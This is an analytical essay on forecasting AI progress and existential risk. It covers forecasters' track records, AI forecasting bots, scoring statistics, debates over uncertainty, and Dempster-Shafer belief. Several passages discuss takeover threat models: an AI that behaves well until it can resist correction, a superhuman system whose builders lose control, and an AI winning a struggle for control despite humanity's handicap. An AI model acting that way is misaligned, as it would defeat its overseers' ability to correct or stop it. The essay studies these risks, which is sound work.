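The median forecast was almost exactly right on research problems and mathematics, but the forecasters had some help because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Forecasts made before that were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

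Survey respondents also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for hacking and 58% for revenue, so respondents were overconfident on the questions that surprised them most.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged the forecasters more harshly. Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts had done better but still expected too little, and company leaders had expected slightly too much. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted a lower score, but AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

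The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem as prestigious as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

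The reviews are consistent once we account for who was forecasting and how far ahead. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting only one year ahead and were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most of Todd's comparisons involve more cautious groups or longer horizons. Both reviews found that people had underestimated revenue, by about half in Epoch AI's review. In Todd's, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed it by July.

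Todd traces many of his errors to one cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. If other forecasters did the same, their many misses come largely from a single mistake.

Rankings by short-term accuracy are hard to use because when AI outruns nearly everyone's forecasts, the top places go to people who expected fast progress, whether they had good reasons or expect it every year. In the AI Digest survey, which is only a small check, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results didn't show whom to trust even on timing.

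### AI systems as forecasters

The most accurate short-term forecasters may soon be AI systems, if they aren't already. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI model had done before.

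The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The institute hasn't asked superforecasters the newer questions, so it adjusts the scores for difficulty and admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* relays superforecasters' further objections that questions about weather, sport and finance reward access to data more than judgement, and that with many systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* adds that AI has not matched Good Judgment's forecasters in work for clients, though it calls the sample small.

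*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), identifies a different weakness. On market questions, entrants see the current market price, so a system that copies it will look skilled. Dominus compared the entrants' scores with the score of the price they had received. Of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The two are level, but neither has been shown to add information beyond the market price. For extinction by AI there is no useful price to copy, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

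Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

and a question that resolves no uses the probabilities of "no". In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. In early 2026 the average was −1.25. By the summer it was −0.26, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a gap of about a quarter of one percent and far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

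Some people in the field have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. An AI system came third, behind two humans, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says AI is now close to competing with the best human forecasters, which he had judged it unable to do a year earlier. He works with the company whose system came third, but he compares such cups to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

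De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is stamina, because in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week and ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. This works for a typical tournament question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, but helps far less with an event that has no base rate. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but says researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other kinds. His first example is the conditional forecast, which is what a government weighing a policy most needs.

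Early evidence suggests that forecasters who are equally skilled in the short term can still disagree about the long term. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. In September 2026, the median estimate from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13% in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters might give a higher figure today, but neither group's record on short-term questions such as car deliveries shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

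### How many questions it takes to expose an inflated estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make two objections to relying on track records. One is that a good record on one kind of question may not be relevant to another. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the claim.

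The other problem is statistical, and would apply even if the questions were relevant. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need around a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

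Those figures depend on F and G forecasting different events. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from one of them happening to get harder questions, and averaging that out takes an enormous number of questions. If both answer the same questions, as in Metaculus's comparison, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so luck on those affects both scores equally.

Let e be G's floor (here 1%), and take a question whose true probability p is below e. With the logarithmic score, where lower is better, G's penalty minus F's is

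about e − p, if the event does not happen

−ln(e/p), if it happens

For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, F gains 0.009 each time the event doesn't happen and loses 2.3 when it does, so F is only slightly ahead on average. Across all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, F's lead per question has a mean and variance of e²/4.

After N questions, F's expected lead is therefore N × e²/4, and its standard deviation is √N × e/2. On a bell curve, a 95% chance of being ahead requires the expected lead to be 1.645 standard deviations:

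N × e²/4 = 1.645 × √N × e/2

N ≈ 10.8 / e²

For a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions, roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. About 1,080 of them would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. With so few events, the bell curve is a rough approximation, and a more exact calculation gives about 14/e², or 140,000 questions. For the Brier score, the bell-curve approximation gives about 8/e², or 81,000 questions, instead of a trillion.

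A person who answered 100 questions a week would need 20 years to answer 108,000. In a set of 38 questions spread like this, we would expect fewer than one to have a true probability under 1%. So the objection holds for every track record that human forecasters have.

It is possible to test forecasters on small probabilities. A tester who used only questions with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,100 of them (11 divided by 0.01), and an AI forecaster could answer that many in a day. Gross exaggeration takes fewer questions to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the chance of that result would have been less than 5% had 1% been right.

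It is hard to find 300 events that bear on the question. A forecaster's record on storms, coups and bank failures could show that they inflate small probabilities in general, but not whether their 1% for extinction by AI is inflated, since that estimate might rest on an argument about AI that is unrelated to those events. This is the first objection again, which is the stronger of the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates of rare risks upwards, because they penalise underestimates so severely. They think an unsure forecaster does best to choose the higher end of the plausible range. But the severe penalty applies only when the rare event happens. Suppose the true chance of each event is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Over 69 questions there is an even chance that none of the events occurs, and in that case this forecaster scores better than a rival who correctly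 said 1%. Underestimates, like exaggerations, can therefore go unnoticed in a short record.

The upward push isn't necessarily a distortion either. A forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. In ratio terms, this is much closer to the top of the range than the bottom, but it is also the right figure for calculating expected losses.

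### Whether people who missed the progress missed the danger

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, because most routes to catastrophe begin with dangerous abilities, and abilities that arrive earlier leave less time to prepare. Some of their errors were fairly directly about danger. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks they were wrong mainly because many of them doubted that models could give much practical help to people without expert training.

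The expert panel's figures show roughly how much an estimate should move with new evidence. Its medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A forecaster who accepted both, thought rapid progress 30% likely and ignored anything in between would put the risk at 4.4%. Suppose the results of 2025 and 2026 were 2.5 times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The chance of rapid progress would then rise to 52% and the risk to 6.1%. Even someone who became certain of rapid progress would put the risk no higher than 10%.

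Most of the dispute about danger, however, was about how AI systems would behave and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics score is not evidence about either. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the tournament's participants agreed much more about AI's near-term progress than about its risks. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts remained even when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

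The forecasts that held up also support some of the sceptics' reasoning. The sceptics expected AI to change the physical world and the economy slowly, even if it mastered mental work. Todd finds that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue is an exception, but customers can spend a great deal on AI before total output changes much.

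Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. It seems right to use such a record to decide whose dates to believe, and then to use those dates in estimating the risk. After the past two years, a sceptic who gave a low estimate because advanced AI seemed many decades away has lost much of the reason for it, but there is much less reason to revise the same estimate if it was given because killing a tenth of humanity is very hard.

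## What unpredictability implies about the size of the risk

Nobody can forecast AI reliably, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think predictions of catastrophe are therefore too flimsy to worry about, while others think building something that nobody can predict is dangerous. Two bloggers set out the main positions in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4.

### Cowen's agnosticism

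In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology. No one foresaw that Gutenberg's press would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or that it would be used to print the works of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. No one at the start of the fossil fuel era knew much about what was coming either. Cowen accepts that people can predict short-term effects, though imperfectly. For longer-term effects he recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction by AI.

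Even a correct prediction of harm can be a poor guide to whether a technology should be stopped. Someone in 1450 who foresaw that the printing press would contribute to a century of religious wars would still, in Cowen's view, have been wrong to stop it, because its benefits were larger and much harder to imagine.

Cowen also has an explanation for why clever people persuade themselves to expect disaster. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is short. A story in which society adapts has thousands of parts that must fit together, and nobody can describe them in advance. The longer people argue about the future, the easier it becomes to picture disaster and the harder it becomes to picture survival. They would grow more pessimistic whether or not AI was dangerous. Cowen calls their confidence an "illusion of predictability".

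If Cowen is right, a persuasive argument for catastrophe is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and then hears such an argument. If people would be just as likely to produce it in a world where AI was safe as in one where AI was dangerous, the estimate should stay at 5%. If it was 1.5 times as likely to appear in the dangerous world, the estimate should rise to 7.3%. Cowen's point is therefore a reason to raise the estimate only slightly or not at all, but not a reason to lower it.

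### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that AI will be fine because nobody knows how it will go. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No one would conclude that the ship was harmless just because they couldn't predict what would happen next.

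Alexander objects to estimating a risk by counting possible outcomes, because the outcomes listed are not equally likely or equally detailed. An optimist could list a hundred possibilities for the aliens, who might be scientists, or missionaries, or on their way to colonise Venus, or long dead. If they kill everyone in only one of the hundred, the optimist would put the risk at 1%, and a longer list would make that estimate smaller. Cowen's remark that all specific futures are unlikely has the same weakness, because many unlikely futures can add up to a large risk. Imagine 1,000 detailed futures with a probability of 0.1% each. If everyone dies in 10 of them, the risk of extinction is 1%, and if everyone dies in 400, it is 40%.

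The starship is frightening partly because people know that its builders have far better technology than ours and have chosen to come here. An unexplored cave is also full of unknowns, but it doesn't frighten people who stay outside. So the example shows that something can be both very uncertain and very dangerous, but the danger comes from the ship's known features.

Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, because he leaves out Cowen's reply to the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane without any idea whether it could land. Cowen says that staying on the ground isn't an option, because he thinks Americans' decades of safety and slow technological change are ending whatever happens with AI. If people must face radical uncertainty anyway, he argues, they may as well get something for it. His advice to "take the plunge" therefore depends on a comparison with the alternatives.

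But that comparison is full of forecasts. Cowen expects AI to bring immense benefits, to help against other existential risks and to prolong American dominance, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. If no one can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, these predictions are in as much trouble as the pessimists'. In a podcast interview that Cowen (2023) announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the people who fear destruction need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to expand the state's power over an uncertain risk. That is a reasonable view about who should have to justify a policy. It still doesn't say how large the risk is, and Alexander complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. (Alexander's own estimate at the time was 33%.)

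### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander also proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, as with the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" In his view, anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on some information and should say what it is.

The rule of assigning 50% when totally uncertain works for a single meaningless question, since there is no reason to prefer yes to no, but it fails for several related questions. For example, a totally uncertain person would give a 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 and a 50% chance that it will do so by 2100. Extinction by 2030 also counts as extinction by 2100, so giving both the same probability implies certainty that AI will not cause extinction between 2031 and 2100, which contradicts the person's total uncertainty.

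The answer also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If they give every outcome equal probability and list only extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%. If they split survival into miserable and happy, extinction gets a third, and if they split it into 99 kinds, extinction gets 1%. Alexander rejects this counting method in the starship example.

Nobody is totally uncertain about AI and extinction. People know, for example, that humanity has lasted a few hundred thousand years and that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person. Alexander is right that ignorance alone can't justify a low estimate, but it can't justify 50% either.

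### The airliner and the first rocket

Uncertainty has opposite effects in different kinds of undertaking. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, calls the two kinds default-success and default-failure. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board.)

Modern aviation is a *default-success* situation. Decades of engineering, checklists and investigations have produced overlapping safeguards, so an airliner usually crashes only if several things go wrong together, such as bad weather, a misunderstood radio message and a skipped checklist item. Most surprises are therefore harmless.

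The test launch of a new rocket is a *default-failure* situation, in which most surprises are bad. Thousands of parts must work together for the first time, and one bad valve can be enough to destroy the rocket. Even if the engineers fix that valve, another fault may destroy the rocket anyway. The essay describes new software the same way, since it tends to fail on the first few tries, and also computer security, where an intelligent opponent is looking for whatever the designers missed.

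Doubt about a risk estimate can lower it or raise it, as two made-up examples show. Suppose an analyst predicts an 80% chance that tomorrow's flight will crash, but there is an even chance that the analyst's reasoning is worthless. If it is worthless, the flight has only the ordinary chance of crashing, perhaps one in a million, so the overall estimate falls from 80% to 40%. Now suppose an engineer calculates a 10% chance that a new rocket will fail, and there is again an even chance that the calculation is worthless. If half of first launches without a trustworthy calculation fail, the overall estimate rises from 10% to 30%.

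The essay applies this to a common exchange in which Alice gives a high probability of doom and Bob replies that her estimate should be lower because the future is hard to predict. The writer has heard Bob's argument used to lower 10% to 0.5% and 90% to 10%, which suggests that it doesn't support any particular number. Alice and Bob may agree completely about how unpredictable AI is but disagree about what happens when plans go wrong, and the essay's advice to Bob is to name concrete reasons for hope. People who said in February 2020 that COVID would be a disaster got many details wrong, but they were right about the main prediction because it didn't depend on those details.

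### Which kind of situation AI is

Readers of the essay replied that it assumes what it needs to prove. One wrote that default failure requires a model in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random and unfriendly goal, "but that's precisely the model that is being contested". The same reader later added that a very high risk would obviously follow if past accidents were a good comparison for an existential catastrophe, but that sceptics doubt the comparison. The writer conceded that the essay alone should not convince a sceptic that the risk is high. Choosing between the airliner and the rocket is again a choice of reference class, with the same difficulty as choosing between past inventions and rival species.

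The comparison can still help identify what the two sides disagree about. Rocket engineers learn by losing rockets, and after enough launches they go from failing by default to succeeding by default. AI developers have also released many models, watched them misbehave and corrected them. If they can keep doing this with far more capable systems, the rocket's first launch is the wrong comparison. The first launch is a better comparison if a system can behave well until it has the power to resist correction, because developers would then get only one attempt at building a system that still behaves well once it has that power.

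A failed rocket launch usually destroys only the rocket. The record of first attempts supports the claim that the first superhuman AI will not work as intended, but the claim that such a failure would kill a large part of humanity needs a separate argument about what a malfunctioning superintelligence would do.

Doubts about that argument's premises support the optimists. A reader compared the situation to fear of a gigantic bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. Doubts about whether anyone can make or store the chemical, or whether it would react at all, are reasons to be less afraid. For AI, the corresponding doubts are whether a godlike system is possible, whether anyone will build one, and whether it might be easy to align. Someone could consistently believe that a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably be disastrous, that surprises would mostly make the outcome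 worse, and that there is a fair chance nobody builds one this century.

### Foreseeing the end without the path

Some of the most pessimistic writers agree that AI is hard to predict in almost every detail, but say the outcome is still predictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea in *Belief in Intelligence* with an imagined game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same next move for both, but he can still predict that Kasparov will win.

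He compares this to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't tell which way his friend will turn at the next junction, but he is confident they will arrive. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which separates "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that where a system ends up is an easy call, while the date, the method and the sequence of steps are hard ones. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first would be ready to test in six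 years. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's one easy call about AI is that people who build a superhuman system will by default lose control of it. Also on the website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as a comparison to argue that the smarter AIs are, the harder it is to predict their actions and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

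Other examples in the book work for a different reason. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a passage about a lottery ticket and an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, or where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ticket will almost certainly lose and the ice will melt. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million combinations, and only one wins. The ticket is likely to lose because the losing combinations outnumber the winning one and the draw favours none of them, not because anyone is steering towards a loss.

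The argument about AI needs both kinds of prediction, because the comparison with Stockfish gives no information about what an AI will aim for. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go faces a similar problem. If the driver picks one of 1,000 places at random, the chance of reaching the airport is 0.1%, so the passenger can confidently predict missing the flight. If the driver is a friend who heard the request over a bad phone line, the chance of reaching the airport might be 80%. A forecast of near-certain disaster requires an AI's aims to be more like the random choice, with almost any aim it might have being incompatible with human survival. Optimists think training is more like the request over the bad phone line. The experiments with insecure code give some support to each side, since narrow training produced malicious tendencies that nobody had asked for, and a small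 amount of further training removed them.

### Whether intelligence defeats prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, deny that knowing an AI's goal is a way around the problem of predicting it. Everyone knows that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is trying to win. They consider three things that the "goal" of a more general system might be:

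- It might be a summary of what the system tends to do. To know the goal, people would then have to know the behaviour already.
- It might be something the system learned in training. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to like red ground, and once it has access to paint it may start painting the floor.
- It might be something that engineers wrote into the system directly. This would solve the problem, but nobody builds advanced AI this way.

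They also make a more ambitious argument that would rule out reliable prediction altogether. An intelligent system can't know for certain how it will decide a question until it has weighed the reasons. If people had a simple procedure for predicting whether the system's decisions would be safe, the system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result in advance. That contradicts the first premise, so no such procedure exists.

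The argument's first step is supported by intuition rather than proof, and the argument rules out only predictions made "for certain". A woman deciding what to cook tonight doesn't know what she will choose, but she knows she won't poison her guests. The argument leaves room for a forecast that a system is 99.99% likely to stay within some broad limit, which would be extremely valuable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about a 2021 mathematical result that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will harm people. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it works as a calculator either, but engineers still make reliable calculators.

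*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A more intelligent agent has a better model of the world. To predict everything it does, a less intelligent agent would have to reproduce that model, which by definition it can't. This is a good reason not to expect exact predictions, but it doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's forecast about Kasparov. The essay accepts that people would have to predict an AI's goals instead, and argues that these predictions need to be more accurate as systems become more capable, because a more capable system will push a slightly wrong goal to greater extremes.

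Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that if prediction is impossible, advanced AI is "intrinsically unsafe", since the burden of proof lies with whoever calls a system safe. "Unsafe" here means that nobody has shown the system to be safe. An aircraft regulator grounds a plane that hasn't passed its tests for the same reason, even though the plane might never crash. If an AI's intelligence makes its behavior impossible to predict, we also can't predict that it will destroy humanity.

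### What chess players have to go on

The outcome of a chess game is easy to predict for reasons that don't carry over to AI. Both players want to win, and the rules define winning. One player's gain is always the other's loss, whereas people and an AI system might want compatible things. The players also start with equal forces.

Above all, there is a record. Chess ratings come from the results of past games, and a standard formula turns the gap d between two ratings into the weaker player's expected score:

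expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with the human record of 2882. Without relying on any theory of intelligence, we can infer from this 818-point gap that the best human player in history would score a little under 1% against it.

Players even know roughly how much a handicap is worth. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal recalls childhood games against a much stronger father who started without his queen. This gave titotal a chance of winning, but titotal still lost many of the games. In 2020 the chess program Komodo accepted a smaller handicap, starting two pawns down, and beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. An AI system in conflict with humanity would also start with a handicap, because people own the power stations,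 the chip factories and the armies. No such conflict has happened, so no one knows how much that handicap would be worth.

Stockfish beats people at chess even though it still evaluates some positions less accurately than they do. An AI system might likewise win a struggle for control without surpassing people at everything, which weakens one common reason for optimism.

A conditional forecast is still possible. If a system is far more capable than people, has aims that conflict with theirs, and can act on those aims, it will probably get its way, and people can predict this without knowing how it will do so. This forecast is useful, but each of its three conditions needs separate evidence.

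### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A person who finds an argument for catastrophe convincing should still allow for a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

P = w × p(model) + (1 − w) × p(otherwise)

where w is the probability that the argument is sound, p(model) is the risk according to the argument, and p(otherwise) is the risk if the argument is unsound.

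They were thinking mainly of very small risks. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the same reasoning against a physicist who had spoken of probabilities below 10^(−40), because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

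Ord and colleagues estimate w, the chance that an argument is sound, by multiplying the chances that its background theory is adequate, that the model built from the theory is adequate, and that the arithmetic is right. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time even though lives depend on them, so the chance of an arithmetic error can matter by itself when the stated risk is tiny. In an argument about AI, the theory and the model are more likely to be wrong than the arithmetic. If their chances of being adequate are 60% and 50%, and the arithmetic has a 99% chance of being right, w is about 30%.

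The formula works in both directions, because doubt pulls very high estimates down just as it pulls very low ones up. Here are four people who all accept that a certain argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99% likely:

| Chance that the argument is sound (w) | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 81% | 90% |

The first two people differ mostly in how far they trust the argument, and their estimates are 79 percentage points apart. The third trusts it no more than the second does, but sees AI as an undertaking that fails by default, in which most alternatives to the argument are also disastrous. The essay on default failure presents reasoning like the fourth person's. It starts from an estimate of 99%. The writer accepts that the model is almost certainly wrong but lowers the estimate only to 90%, because he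 or she expects most surprises to be bad. The remaining 10% covers helpful surprises, such as strict regulation or rapid progress in understanding how AI systems work.

Doubting an argument can lower the overall risk only so far. The risk if the argument is unsound can't be less than zero, so the overall risk is at least w × p(model), the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is. Someone who gives the 99% argument a one-in-ten chance of being sound is committed to a risk of at least 9.9%, however little they know about everything else. To keep the overall risk below 0.1%, they would have to put that chance at about one in a thousand or less. But w is also a judgement, and people may say "there's a 10% chance they're right" out of politeness. They couldn't consistently give 10% to each of twenty arguments that contradict one another, because the probabilities would add up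 to more than 100%.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Suppose each of them allowed a 5% chance that the other side's reasoning was right and their own was wrong. The sceptic would move to 1.1% and the concerned participant to 19%. Both changes are about one percentage point, but the sceptic's estimate would be nine times as high as before, while the concerned participant's would barely change. Unpredictability alone is therefore a serious objection to an estimate very close to 0% or 100% but a weak one to anything in the middle, and it doesn't help in choosing between 1.1% and 19%. The sceptic could refuse to allow the 5%, as most people would if the other side were predicting an alien landing, but would then have to explain what is wrong with the argument about AI.

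## Stating ignorance without a single probability

A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might understand the danger well and think it as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards, or might have hardly any idea and choose 25% for lack of a better number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report two more figures to show which they mean.

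*Belief* is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen. *Plausibility* is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Both come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s as a more general form of probability theory.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Suppose a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might have stars too. If someone asks for a single probability, the player might assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones and say 1/3. If the player then turns the die over and finds one star among the hidden faces, all three figures become 2/6.

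### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The last formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence people have. The final column of the table shows the result if the expert instead splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

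| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Probability with ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The experts in the second and third rows would both announce a probability of 25%, but they are telling a policymaker different things. The expert in the second row claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance, so further research would waste money. The expert in the third row has almost no evidence either way and can't rule the catastrophe out, so research might change the estimate completely. Lohn suspects that some people who say "25%" mean the last row: they have a case for catastrophe that they find 25% convincing, and they know of nothing against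 it.

People with very different probabilities can even have the same Belief. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study started at 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures, respectively. The two groups would then agree on the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. The participants' written arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them for these numbers.

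Lohn's formula is only one way to turn the three numbers into a probability. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the equal split, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions. It gives the nearly ignorant expert a probability of 50% instead of 25%. Lohn's formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against an event. For example, it turns [0.001, 0, 0.999] into a probability of 100%. A decision-maker who needs a probability therefore still has to choose how to treat the ignorance.

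A bigger problem is choosing the numbers, because an AI expert has nothing like the faces of a die to count. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they already have, but that is hard to answer without knowing how much information there is. Kutej and Rass (2026) drew on about 370 publications for their review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, and found that methods of this kind lack a common standard of calibration and are hard to validate. Lohn accepts that experts might be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which they have practised more, and says the main aim is to communicate risk better.

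Readers could still mistake a high Plausibility for a measure of danger. Lohn expects that widespread ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large" Plausibilities and lead governments to act more aggressively. But any claim that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 100%, however far-fetched, so a high Plausibility with a low Belief measures ignorance rather than danger.

### Witnesses who can't both be right

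Dempster-Shafer theory also has rules for combining evidence from several sources. Lohn illustrates this with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, says that Colonel Mustard is the killer. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, says it was Professor Plum. If Mrs Peacock is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from her accusation, so the remaining 20% is ignorance and not evidence of Mustard's innocence.

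Assume that there was only one killer and that the witnesses' reliabilities are independent. There are four cases:

| Case | Before rescaling | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Mrs Peacock is reliable, so Mustard did it | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Only Miss Scarlett is reliable, so Plum did it | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Neither is reliable, so the jury knows nothing | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
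| Both are reliable, which is impossible | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

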